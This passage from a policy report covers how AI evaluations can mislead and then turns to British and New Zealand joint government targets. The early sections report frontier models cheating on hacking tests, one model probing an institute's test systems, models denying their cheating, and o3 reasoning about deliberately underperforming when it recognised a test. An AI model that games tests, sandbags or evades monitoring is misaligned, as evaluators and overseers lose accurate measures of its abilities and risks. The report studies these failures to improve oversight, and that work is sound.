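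The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored this behaviour. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the estimate from the usual method.

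None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain an upper limit equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the figures robust.

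METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

Other models have behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it analysed had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the cheating rate for one of them, GPT-5.4, at 14.1 per cent.

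Successful cheating seems to be much rarer, at least in the American institute's older records. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found that models solved the task by cheating in 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that the institutes also used in their joint exercises. On an internal hacking test the figure was 4.8 per cent, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting a particular flaw. Both institutes describe their figures as lower limits. Even a small percentage can badly distort the result if the cheating falls on the few tasks that decide it, as METR found with its longest tasks.

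Faulty tests and cheating can also reinforce each other. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, leaving it with no honest solution. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it and called it wrong less than half the time.

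### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may not behave as it would in ordinary use. METR saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not publish how often this occurred. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which proposed in its written reasoning to answer physics questions wrongly because too good a score would bring a penalty. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

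These observations show that evaluation awareness exists, but they give little indication of how common it is. The frequency matters because it affects how far test results can be wrong. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks. If it recognises 80 per cent of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the evaluator will measure a harm rate of only 2 per cent. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10 per cent. A model that held back in a test of dangerous abilities would likewise look less capable than it is.

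### Safety scores that follow capability

Even an honest score on a sound test can mislead if it measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues estimated the general capability of dozens of models from standard tests and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model, as it already intended, and present the higher safety score as progress in safety.

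Later measurements suggest that some kinds of unsafe behaviour do not follow capability so closely. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training explains much of the difference between models. However, it tested only five models, so it could have missed any correlation that was not very strong. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable, but customers who demanded exceptions to company policy were roughly four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4 Turbo.

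The institutes' joint exercise on agents revealed the opposite problem, as a model looked safer in Farsi partly because it was less capable. A safety score can therefore change with a model's capability even when its tendency to attempt harm stays the same. Before setting a target for such a score, governments would need to check how much it changes when only capability changes. Otherwise they might credit developers with progress that would have happened without the target, or penalise them for building more capable models.

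### One test for many governments

When several governments adopt the same test, a developer gains more by gaming it. Suppose it costs $5 million to tune a model to one test without making the model safer, and passing is worth $1 million in each of ten countries. If each country has its own test, the developer would spend $5 million to gain $1 million each time, so it has no reason to try. If all ten use the same test, it can spend $5 million once and gain $10 million.

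A common test does stop developers from looking for the most lenient institute. Suppose ten institutes use different tests, each of which independently misses a certain hazard 30 per cent of the time. A company whose model has that hazard, and which needs only one pass for its advertising, will get at least one 97 per cent of the time. With one common test, it will pass 30 per cent of the time. The earlier calculation in favour of different tests assumed that somebody would act on any single failure. If companies can advertise a pass while everyone ignores the failures, different tests may offer less protection than a common one.

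More people will also inspect a test that ten governments use, though they may take a long time to find its faults. SWE-bench Verified had faults in at least 82 of its 500 problems, and the industry used it for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit. Kirgis and colleagues had finished their analysis of the airline test before they learned that another group had already found many of the same errors. They now want a public register of the known faults in each benchmark. The Network would be well placed to keep one, since its members already share their methods and a government that relied on a faulty test would want to know.

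Someone would also need the power to withdraw a bad test. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, notes that the field has no established norms for revising or retiring them. OpenAI could drop two benchmarks within about five months because it only had to stop reporting and recommending them. Ten governments that had written a benchmark into their rules would have to agree that it was faulty and then agree on a replacement. Until they did, the same errors would affect decisions in all ten countries.

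### What the remedies can achieve

Keeping test questions private can help prevent contamination, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. But an evaluator normally tests a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A developer can collect more of them by submitting more versions of a model. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 per cent of the prompts on Chatbot Arena when they had one version of a model on the site, and 19.4 per cent when they had three.

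*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this. Staff from Google, Singapore's institute and several other organisations used a technique that keeps the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator. They believe they were the first to do this with one organisation's leading model and another's closed benchmark. If the technique works reliably, it would remove one of the main objections to testing closed models with private questions. Because a large developer helped to design it, institutes would probably want their own engineers to check it before trusting it.

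Keeping a test secret doesn't fix faulty questions, however, and makes them harder to find. Auditors were able to expose the problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could see the task descriptions, the answers and the hidden checks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks of relying on private evaluators, which keep some or all of their testing process secret. Its examples include Scale AI, which built the American institute's chemistry test.

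Regularly replacing test questions limits the damage when some of them leak. It also helps evaluators detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty. The comparison needs many questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly and 65 of 100 new ones, the 15-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is only just statistically significant. Evaluators also have to be sure that the new questions are no harder, or they may wrongly accuse a developer of contamination. New questions also don't protect against developers who train for the general style of the test. Chatbot Arena gets fresh prompts from its users every day, and Singh and colleagues still suspected developers of tuning their models to it.

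A final score does not show whether an agent solved a task or found the answer online. Evaluators can check this through log analysis, which means examining the full record of what the agent did. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they are looking for, make sure the logs contain all the instructions the agent received, and compare any automated reviewer with human judgement on fresh examples. Evaluators should then count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating took place in failed runs, it would hardly have inflated the score.

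The American institute automated much of this work. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the reviewer as a language model given a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, examples of what does and does not count as cheating, and a category for anything else. People then confirmed every successful case that the institute reported. Reading only a sample by hand would have missed many cases. At the 0.3 per cent rate found on Cybench, someone reading 100 random transcripts would have had only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing even one case.

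Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to the method. Some people argue that evaluators should simply write better tests, but agents keep finding shortcuts that the writers did not foresee. Others think that only the outcome matters, so a win by an unexpected route still counts. This has some force when a test looks for dangerous abilities, because a real attacker would not care which route the model took. But a leaked answer or a bug in the scoring software exists only in the test and would not help an attacker. Logs help evaluators tell whether the model won by a route that would also work outside the test.

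A more practical objection is that automated reviewers also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task. They are probably right, but after the automated grader's errors in the institutes' second joint exercise, comparing the reviewers' findings with human judgement looks essential. AISI goes further and has people review the transcripts for all its published capability results. As far as it knows, none of those results came from cheating, but it says it cannot guarantee this. AISI also lacked full access to the written reasoning of two models in its cheating analysis, and it worries that pressure for quick results will leave less time for checking.

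Turning the number of detected cheating attempts into a target would be risky. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and would worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer with a target to meet could train its model until fewer attempts were detected. The institutes might then not be able to tell from the number whether the model had become more honest or only harder to catch.

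Using several tests for one risk helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. Without the test of how agents respond to pressure, two models with similar reliability scores would have looked equally fit to deal with airline customers. METR could fall back on other benchmarks when its own measurement failed, but OpenAI had supplied those scores, so they gave less independent support than an institute's own scores would have. Two safety tests that both follow general capability, as many did in Ren and colleagues' study, would add even less, because they might agree about every new model and be wrong about the same ones.

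### What evaluators should publish

Several of these remedies depend on secrecy, but outsiders need openness to check the results. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) addresses this conflict. It calls good reporting a prerequisite for meaningful oversight and says evaluators should publish enough for others to understand a result and use it responsibly. According to UK AISI, the paper recommends that evaluators state each test's purpose and method clearly but withhold details such as datasets on hacking and on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards, and what they have learned about jailbreaks.

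This is sensible, but the exceptions cover much of what the institutes most need to test, and also the material outsiders would need to find mistakes. For example, a description of SWE-bench Verified's purpose and method would not have revealed that a correct repair failed because it used the wrong function name.

For jailbreak testing, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that the public see overall results, while authorised reviewers and the organisations affected could get controlled access to the detailed evidence. Those organisations include developers, who have a fair claim to know why their models failed but are also the most able to train a model on the questions. An institute could reduce this problem by showing developers only the questions it is about to retire.

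*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for research papers. Researchers would publish their evidence by default, or show it to a small confidential panel if publication would be dangerous. If they couldn't show it even to the panel, they could make only a limited claim. The same rule would stop an institute from declaring a model safe based on a test that nobody else had seen.

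Evaluators can also prove that they did not change a secret test after seeing the results. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments, in which an evaluator publishes a short code computed from the test file before running the test. If anyone later changes a question, the file no longer produces the same code. The code doesn't show whether the questions are good, so someone independent still has to read them.

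The Network's members could do this for one another. French specialists, for example, could check Britain's private questions about viruses without publishing them. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a government whose own companies will take the test has a reason to give them the questions. The members would therefore have to agree on who may see a test and how to trace a leak.

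Institutes would also need to prevent secrecy from giving developers a veto over the results. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, the company could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on its confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and was content with how OpenAI carried out that check. An institute with the same terms could keep its questions secret from a developer and still need that developer's permission to publish a bad result.

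## Joint targets between British government departments, 1998–2010

The AI safety institutes have not yet shared a target, but British government departments did so for about a decade. Unlike the Network, the departments had a central authority with power over their budgets. Every two or three years the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, reviewed public spending and set budgets for the next three years. From 1998 it also made Public Service Agreements with the departments, which stated what they would achieve in return for the money. Each agreement contained an overall aim, several objectives, targets for each objective and a statement of who was accountable, according to *Measuring the Performance of Government Departments* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament. One target from 1998, cited in the Office's *Taking the Measure of Government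 Performance* (2010), was to cut the backlog of council house repairs by at least 250,000 by March 2002.

Departments came to hold targets jointly in two main ways. For priorities such as drug misuse, unemployment and crime, the government wrote agreements that covered several departments at once. In other cases two departments had overlapping objectives, as when the Treasury and the Department for International Development (DFID), the aid ministry, both wanted to reduce the debts of the poorest countries. Sustainable development concerned too many departments for either approach, so the environment ministry drew up a common set of indicators, which 12 of the 17 main departments reflected in their own agreements without sharing a target. Even with the Treasury in charge, three-quarters of departments told the National Audit Office that it was a great challenge to agree outcome measures that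 other departments shared or influenced.

The number of targets fell from 560 in 1998 to 160 in 2000, 127 in 2002 and 106 in 2004, while the share that were joint grew. The National Audit Office's *Joint Targets* (2005) reports that more than 20 per cent were joint in 2004, or at least 22 targets. That was almost double the share in 2000, which implies that about 18 of the 160 targets were joint that year. James and Nakamura (2015) counted 38 joint targets out of 180 for 2000. Their total is higher than the auditors', so they may have counted some targets once for each department that held them.

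In 2007 the government made every agreement joint. There were now 30, and each had a lead department, a published plan of who would contribute what, and a board of senior officials from the main departments involved. Departments listed their own work separately. The 30 agreements had 152 indicators, but only 40 had a specific level to reach, compared with more than half of the targets in earlier rounds. The Treasury had told departments to set such a level only if they were confident it was the best way to get results. For other indicators, movement in the right direction could count as success.

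In 2010, the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition replaced the Labour government and abolished the agreements Labour had created. According to James and Nakamura, the coalition concentrated on reducing budgets instead of setting out the results it wanted.

### Four targets in international policy

The 2005 audit is the closest study of what joint ownership changed. The auditors chose four joint targets from DFID's 2003–06 agreement. They interviewed staff in the five responsible departments and in the Cabinet Office and the environment ministry, which helped with the work but didn't own a target. They compared the departments' plans and progress reports, and held workshops with officials to map what influenced each outcome.

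| Target | Departments that owned it | Effect on joint work, according to the auditors | Progress reported by DFID, December 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Britain's contribution to preventing and managing conflict more effective | DFID, Foreign Office, Ministry of Defence | Arrangements changed, but at least as much because of pooled budgets | Too early to say |
| Secure irrevocable debt relief for three-quarters of eligible poor countries by 2006 | DFID, Treasury | Little, since they already worked together | On course |
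| Help make progress towards the United Nations' development goals for 2015 | DFID, Treasury | Some stimulus, and a signal to other countries | On course on four of five measures |
| Secure agreement to a significant reduction in trade barriers by 2005 | Department of Trade and Industry, DFID, Foreign Office | Little, since they already worked together | Slippage |

Officials in different departments largely agreed on what each target meant, but they often wanted it for different reasons. The Foreign Office hoped that preventing conflict would make Britain safer, while DFID hoped it would reduce poverty in Africa. The auditors did not consider this a problem in itself, but warned that such partners could diverge if circumstances changed.

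The auditors were less satisfied with the analysis behind the targets. Treasury guidance told departments to work out what caused an outcome, which actions would influence it and who should take them. None of the partnerships had used formal tools to work through these steps together. Officials replied that events moved too fast, that they lacked good information and needed to stay flexible. The auditors accepted some of this but thought the problems were too complicated to analyse informally. When officials used a formal method on the dispute over Kashmir, they came up with 28 options, ten of which could be added to the existing strategy. On trade, the departments had relied mainly on one round of world trade talks, and they had no formal alternative when a ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003.

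The departments knew roughly what their partners did, but they had not formally divided the work, and none of the four targets had a single project manager. For a time it was unclear whether the conflict target belonged to the three departments or to the staff who ran their pooled budgets, so the Treasury asked both for reports. The environment ministry was important to the trade negotiations because of its role in European farm policy, but it did not own the trade target. It worked with the target's owners both before and after the target was set. The auditors concluded that a formal joint target had made little difference.

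Monitoring varied just as much. For the trade target, DFID's plan had 11 milestones and the Department of Trade and Industry's had two. The joint plan for conflict prevention in 2005–08 had no milestones within that period, and officials had worked on the previous conflict target for more than two years before they had any figures to judge it by. Partners also reported different results for the same target. On debt relief in 2001–04, DFID reported that progress was below target, while the Treasury reported that the target had been met. Their reports became more consistent in the next period.

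Officials told the auditors that joint targets motivated them and encouraged joint work. But working arrangements rarely changed much, and officials dealing with debt relief said the target did not drive what they did. The exception was conflict prevention, where the three departments had combined their existing conflict budgets into two pools, one for Africa and one for the rest of the world, with extra money from the Treasury. The pools' programmes cost £134 million in 2003–04. The government created the pools before it set the target, so the target can't have caused them. An evaluation by the University of Bradford found that the pools paid for worthwhile work with apparently positive effects, but could not establish whether the benefits justified the funding.

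This suggests that money changed how departments worked more than joint ownership did. But the sample was small, with only four targets from one department's agreement, and there was no comparison group. In all four cases the departments had already worked together to some degree, so there was less for a target to change. Departments with no such history might have responded more strongly, or might never have agreed to a joint target.

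The audit also describes a case in which departments acted against their incentive to game a target. The debt relief target counted countries that completed an international scheme, which gave the Treasury and DFID a reason to hurry countries through it and to ignore eligible countries that had not yet joined, since those would take longer. In 2003 Niger and Ethiopia were close to completing the scheme but would still have had more debt than they could sustain. The two departments argued for extra relief against reluctant creditors, including the United States and Germany, even though this delayed both countries' completion and so slowed progress on the target. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund approved the extra relief in April 2004. Officials who cared about the target's purpose could put it ahead of the number because they faced little penalty for a lower one.

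### Setting goals, detecting failure and correcting it

James and Nakamura compared the system to a control mechanism such as a thermostat, which needs a set temperature, a thermometer and a way to turn on the heating. A shared target would likewise need departments to agree on a goal, notice when they were falling short and have a reason to act. The researchers examined the targets set in 2000 and interviewed ten senior officials, three from the Treasury and seven from five other departments. They looked most closely at employment, where departments work on a problem at the same time, and at criminal justice, where police, prosecutors and courts handle a case in turn.

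Goal-setting worked best. All ten officials said the agreements had greatly increased discussion of policy between departments. The Treasury's control of spending helped, since departments had to discuss their plans with it anyway. But the goals did not always match. The education and social security departments had three identical employment targets under different objectives. The education department's objective was only to help people without a job into work, while social security also had to protect those in greatest need.

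James and Nakamura also thought the joint targets were too vague. Of the 38 they counted, 33 concerned outcomes in society, such as public confidence in the justice system, and five concerned what departments produced. Of the 142 targets held by single departments, 56 concerned outcomes. This difference is weak evidence that departments were avoiding commitments, because departments are most likely to overlap in their effects on society. Joint targets would therefore tend to concern outcomes even if departments were trying to be precise.

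Progress on the joint targets was poorly measured. Nobody could assess four of the 38, and some of the measures for the others covered only part of what they were supposed to. Officials judged public confidence in the whole justice system by a single survey question about how well the police did their job. The departments responsible for courts and prosecutions could therefore meet or miss that target because of how the public rated the police.

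The effort to speed up justice had a more basic problem. The government wanted to shorten the time from arrest to sentence and required the departments to set a target by March 2001 for how long cases should take from charge to completion. By 2002 they still had not agreed on one. They did have a target for persistent young offenders, which was to halve the time from 142 days to 71. James and Nakamura found interim reports on this target but no final result. The Home Office, which was responsible for the police, nevertheless concluded that the overall target had been met. Incompatible information systems contributed to the difficulty, as did the independence of judges, whom no department could order to work faster.

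Correction was the weakest part. A cabinet committee discussed results, and officials had to explain them, but no minister, official or department faced a formal penalty for missing a target. Personal appraisals rarely assigned blame for joint targets. Most of the officials thought this was sensible, because an outcome such as employment has many causes, though one said that having a number made him pay more attention to work he shared with another department. When progress was slow, the government often changed the target or extended its deadline. It carried four of the five joint criminal justice targets over into later years. It dropped the fifth, on speed, after merging part of it into another target that had no figure for speed.

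In employment policy the government eventually brought the divided work under one department. That removed the boundary the joint targets were supposed to bridge.

Departments had little reason to falsify results because so little was at stake. James and Nakamura contrast them with local services under central targets, such as hospitals, where managers had much more to lose and gaming was a greater concern. Departments could also protect themselves earlier, when they negotiated their targets with the Treasury. If a department helped to write a vague target and then reported late, it had no need to manipulate the numbers.

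### Who answered to Parliament

In Britain each minister answers to Parliament for a department, and most committees of MPs follow a single department. Several ministers answered for a joint target, and their departments' committees could each leave it to the others. The public administration committee could look across departments, as its chairman pointed out in a debate (Hansard, 2004), but it could not make other committees examine joint targets.

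Parliamentary committees paid little attention to targets of any kind. *Performance anxiety* (Talbot and Johnson, 2007) described most committees' work on public service agreements as "scrutiny lite". The Public Accounts Committee, the senior committee examining public spending, appeared to have done very little. Claudia Wood of the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, explained in *Whitehall targets not credible, says SMF* (Public Finance, 2005) that committee chairs could choose their subjects and had no statutory duty to examine any particular one.

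MPs also lacked an independent check on the results. *Treasury rebuffs calls for more scrutiny of Whitehall targets* (Public Finance, 2003) reports that the public administration committee asked for one in July 2003 and the Treasury refused in November. The National Audit Office began to check the systems that produced the figures, but it gave no opinion on whether the published figures were accurate. When DFID and the Treasury disagreed about debt relief, no outside body had the routine job of deciding who was right.

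A target that belonged to one department could have much greater consequences. Estelle Morris resigned as education secretary in 2002 after schools missed targets for literacy and numeracy. *MPs take a shot at targets* (Shaw and Thornton, 2003) reported that the public administration committee called it absurd that she had felt forced to go. Morris told the committee that ministers whose careers depended on targets would be reluctant to commit themselves to meaningful ones (*Morris and Boateng differ on worth of targets*, Public Finance, 2003). If she was right, a government that holds someone personally responsible for meeting a target should expect less demanding targets.

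Nothing comparable seems to have happened over a joint target. When the trade talks stalled, the departments broadened the target for the next period to include most of their work on trade. The Foreign Office still supported the aim but gave up its share of the target because it was under pressure to reduce its targets. An education secretary told MPs that departments wanted to share the credit for meeting joint targets but nobody wanted the blame for missing them.

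The Home Office often took the lead on criminal justice targets even before 2007. James and Nakamura found that having a lead department partly solved the problem of responsibility, but also made a supposedly joint arrangement mainly the Home Office's. Their evidence concerns the targets of 2000, so it doesn't show whether the boards and joint plans of 2007 kept the other departments more involved.

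The National Audit Office thought in 2010 that the published plans had made each department's expected contribution easier to understand. But it found accountability weaker than it should have been, partly because it was often unclear what a lead department had to achieve. For 36 per cent of the indicators, the basis for claiming success was unclear or open to dispute. Most indicators also did not separate the government's effect from other influences. For example, the indicators for the agreement to reduce the impact of conflict, which the Foreign Office led, measured conflict reliably but could not show how much Britain or anyone else had done to reduce it. MPs knew which department to question, but the department could reasonably reply that the result was outside its control.

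A lead department also had limited power to make its partners contribute. The Treasury still allocated money to each department separately, and settled some of the 2007 budgets before it announced the agreements. By contrast, New Zealand later made the heads of several agencies collectively responsible.

Data quality improved. The auditors rated 30 per cent of the data systems for the 2002 targets as fit for purpose, and 58 per cent of those for the 2007 indicators. Some of the improvement came from outside criticism. The Foreign Office used to judge the effectiveness of international institutions by asking its own staff abroad. After the auditors objected, a panel that included an outside expert and representatives of DFID or the Ministry of Defence reviewed the staff's opinions. Both of those departments had shared the earlier conflict target with the Foreign Office, so the outside expert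 was probably more independent than they were.

### Cross-government work since 2010

Later governments returned to shared goals under other names. In October 2021 the government published 76 priority outcomes, of which 20 involved more than one department. Nine departments shared the outcome on reducing crime. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2023) describes problems much like those of 2005. It was not always clear which departments were involved in a policy, and the departments responsible for one shared outcome had not all reported it consistently.

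The Treasury and the Cabinet Office surveyed officials about the obstacles in early 2022. Of the 229 who replied, 62 per cent named other departments' unwillingness to share data as a major barrier, and 45 per cent named conflicting ministerial priorities. Nearly half had trouble finding the right person to talk to in another department. Officials who chose to reply may have had more trouble than most, so the percentages may overstate how common these problems were.

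The government still usually relied on money to encourage joint work. A Shared Outcomes Fund, started in 2019, had made £600 million available and supported 44 projects by May 2023. Yet the auditors still saw little reason for a department to pay for a programme that would benefit another, as Dietrichson's model predicts when departments have separate targets. Departments made only 28 joint bids for funding in the 2021 spending review, which a senior Treasury official told MPs was "really disappointing" (Owen (2024), in *‘Disappointing’ lack of joint bids hindering cross government work, says HMT*).

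In February 2024 the Public Accounts Committee urged the Treasury to use its control of spending more firmly. It wanted the Treasury to approve a project only if the department had shown which cross-cutting aim it served and how it would evaluate the results, according to Think Digital Partners' *lack of data sharing missing or inadequate data preventing cross government working* (2024). In January 2026 the committee also worked around the division of responsibility between ministries by taking evidence from the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the housing ministry at a single session, as HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* record. Written submissions to that inquiry still included complaints of "fragmented accountability".

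## Collective targets for New Zealand's agencies, 2012–2017

New Zealand took collective responsibility further than Britain, where ministers and officials rarely faced consequences when a joint target failed. By 2016, the heads of New Zealand's agencies could gain or lose a bonus based on what a group of agencies had achieved, regardless of what each had contributed.

The arrangement was a response to earlier reforms. From the late 1980s, New Zealand had split its government into many small, single-purpose agencies. A chief executive ran each agency with great freedom and answered for the services it produced. The State Services Commissioner employed all the chief executives and judged their performance. According to *Interagency Performance Targets* (Scott and Boyd, 2017), this system made agencies efficient at their own work but poor at solving problems they shared.

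Between 2002 and 2004 the government asked groups of agencies to describe their combined effect on society. These effects appeared too slowly for anyone to connect them with the groups' decisions, and interest faded. Agencies then formed looser groups called sectors, which the commissioner's staff praised for signs of cooperation such as a joint strategy. In an example of Goodhart's law, the sectors with the most active committees and the most joint statements were considered high performers, although some had become more interested in working together than in helping the public.

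In 2012 the cabinet chose ten problems that crossed agency boundaries and had resisted earlier efforts. They included long-term unemployment, childhood disease, assaults on children, school qualifications, crime and reoffending. For each problem the cabinet set a public target, usually for 2017, and the government published progress every six months. The government was holding agencies' basic budgets flat after the 2008 financial crisis, so it expected them to meet the targets without new money. The scheme became known as the Results Programme.

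### Three ways of assigning responsibility

At first the commissioner appointed five lead chief executives, each for a group of related targets. Each leader had to persuade the other chief executives to contribute, and would be judged on the group's success or failure in later appraisals. Some officials thought this was an important break from answering only for one's own agency. But the other chief executives felt less committed, much as British criminal justice targets had become mainly the Home Office's responsibility.

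By 2014 the commissioner's staff were appraising all chief executives on their contributions to the joint effort. They could not see from outside who had contributed what, so they judged how cooperatively each person behaved. The chief executives disliked this because they felt it overlooked much of what they did. Judging cooperation also risked repeating the sectors' mistake, since a chief executive can support every joint plan without improving anything for the public.

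By 2016 the commissioner had stopped trying to separate the chief executives' contributions. All those in a group were equally responsible for the result, and their bonuses depended on it. Scott and Boyd admit that this is unfair, because it can reward someone who does little and punish someone whose partners fail. But they think it worked best, because committed people did whatever the group needed.

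In *Using interagency cooperation to lift government performance in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Scott and Boyd (2022) describe how interviews changed their explanation of the programme's success. The theory of free riding predicts that shared responsibility will weaken individual effort. An initial evaluation had suggested that the programme succeeded by making cooperation easier, but the officials they interviewed said that cooperation had stayed hard and that they had persisted because they cared about the goals. Scott and Boyd doubt that bonuses were the main motive. Officials talked about "RR25", their shorthand for reducing reoffending by 25 per cent, because they felt a duty to the public. If that is right, collective responsibility may work much less well for a goal that staff do not value.

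### The size of the group

Many agencies could contribute to a target, but Scott and Boyd found that the most successful groups left the main decisions to two or three. These groups kept the other agencies informed and involved them when necessary. Larger groups took more effort to coordinate, and each member felt less responsible. Scott and Boyd compare this to the Ringelmann effect, the tendency of individuals to become less productive as their group grows.

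Officials also looked for signs of who was really in charge. When a single agency paid for a group's support staff, the others seemed to conclude that they would be blamed less, and their commitment fell. The most successful groups shared this cost. Their ministers also met together and settled conflicting priorities, so that chief executives could keep their promises to one another. The justice ministry, the police and the prison service also pooled part of their budgets in a joint fund for new ideas, which grew to about NZ$100 million in 2016.

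Ten agencies shared the target for reducing businesses' costs of dealing with government, and they got off to a slow start. This fits the finding about group size, but the group had other problems. Many of the agencies had not worked closely together before, and their representatives had to refer most decisions upwards. They were also unsure what they were supposed to achieve, which might have been a problem for a group of three as well. The stated result was a one-stop online shop, the target was a 25 per cent cut in costs, and the measure was a survey of how much effort businesses thought it took to deal with government.

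### Measures that respond quickly

Scott and Boyd think the choice of measures was also important. An agency can control an output, such as the number of places that offer early childhood education, but more places may not do any good. An end outcome, such as how well children do over their whole education, matters more but takes many years to appear. The programme mostly used intermediate outcomes, such as the share of children who attend early education. Scott and Boyd favour measures that show the effect of a new action within six months, so that agencies can drop actions that don't work.

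Their best example is rheumatic fever, an illness that can follow an untreated throat infection and damage the heart. The agencies first tried better screening, but found six months later that cases had fallen very little. They then tried to raise awareness, which also had little effect. Officials had long known that overcrowded housing increased the risk, but health and housing records were separate. Because the target was a two-thirds reduction, the agencies took on the difficult job of combining the records and used them to help children at risk into better housing. Scott and Boyd report that new cases fell by 45 per cent in six months. With fewer than 200 cases a year, a half-yearly figure can change a good deal by chance, but regular figures led the agencies to abandon two weak plans.

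The public reports showed each measure as a line graph and mostly compared progress with the starting point. An agency that improved a lot but just missed its target could therefore celebrate, though it would have counted as failing under a pass mark. This should also reduce gaming, because a manager gains less by moving a number from just below the target to just above it. Scott and Boyd contrast these reports with those of 2002–2004, which went to Parliament and the auditors and made managers defensive.

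Trend reporting can also make failure easier to overlook. Each target had a colour rating from green to red, but the chief executives responsible for the target proposed the rating and ministers confirmed it. Scott and Boyd concede that the public could not see how the ratings were decided. Line graphs can also make progress look larger than it is. In Scott and Boyd's report, the vertical axis of the graph for early childhood education runs only from 94 to 98 per cent, so a rise of two percentage points takes up half the graph's height.

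### How close the agencies came

The official figures vary much more than two accounts of the results suggest. In March 2017 the responsible minister claimed improved outcomes "across every target" (Bennett, 2017, in *Strong Better Public Service results*), and Scott and Boyd likewise describe dramatic improvements in all ten areas.

Most of the figures in the table come from the Ministry of Social Development's *Contributing to Better Public Services* and from *Better Public Services Results For Māori* (2017) by Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori affairs. The number of agencies and the starting figure for online transactions come from Scott and Boyd. The last column is the calculated share of the distance from baseline to target that the agencies had covered. The latest results are for late 2016, several months before most of the deadlines.

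| Measure | Agencies involved | Baseline | Target | Latest result | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month-olds fully immunised | 3 | 84.4% (2012) | 95% by December 2014, then maintained | 93.3% | 84% |
| Rheumatic fever cases per 100,000 people | 3 | 4.0 (2009–2012) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 38% |
| 18-year-olds with a standard school qualification | 3 | 74.3% (2011) | 85% | 85.2% (projected) | All |
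| New pupils who had attended early childhood education | 3 | 94.7% (2011) | 98% | 96.6% | 58% |
| Children with confirmed physical abuse, per year | 4 | 3,110 (2011) | 5% fewer | 3,046 (2.1% fewer) | 41% |
| Reoffending rate | 6 | Level of 2011 | 25% lower | 4.3% lower | 17% |
| Common transactions with government completed online | 8 | 24% (2011) | 70% | 58% | 74% |

Immunisation coverage rose substantially, but by less each year. It increased by 4.5 percentage points between early 2012 and early 2013, then by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6 points in the next three years. The government missed its December 2014 deadline for 95 per cent coverage and still had not reached that level two years later.

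Efforts to reduce rheumatic fever looked more successful in 2015 than in 2016. Scott and Boyd (2022) write that the disease's incidence halved over five years. Te Puni Kōkiri's figures do show a fall from 4.2 cases per 100,000 people in 2011 to 2.1 in 2015. But by the end of 2016, the Ministry of Social Development reported a rate of 3.0, or 137 cases.

The 2.1 per cent fall in child abuse may be better than it looks, because the number had been growing and officials expected it to exceed 4,000 by 2017. If that forecast was sound, the agencies prevented a large increase. But the number rose again in 2016, from 2,968 to 3,046.

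The reoffending rate fell until 2013 and then rose, undoing much of the improvement. Scott and Boyd attribute the rise to success in reducing crime overall, which left fewer first-time and low-risk offenders. Suppose 20 per cent of 700 low-risk offenders and 50 per cent of 300 high-risk offenders reoffend. In total, 290 of the 1,000, or 29 per cent, reoffend. If prevention halves the low-risk group, the number of reoffenders falls to 220, but they make up 34 per cent of the remaining 650 offenders. Officials later redesigned the measure to compare the number of reoffenders with the whole population.

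The table does not show a clear advantage for small groups. When three agencies shared a target, results ranged from meeting it to falling far short, and the eight agencies responsible for online services made most of the improvement their target required. This does not refute Scott and Boyd, whose finding concerns the number of agencies that made the main decisions. But the justice ministry, the police and the prison service had central roles in both the crime and reoffending targets, so the size of the core group cannot explain why the results differed. By March 2017, recorded crime had fallen by 13 per cent, close to the original target of 15 per cent, while reoffending had hardly improved.

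### The targets that changed

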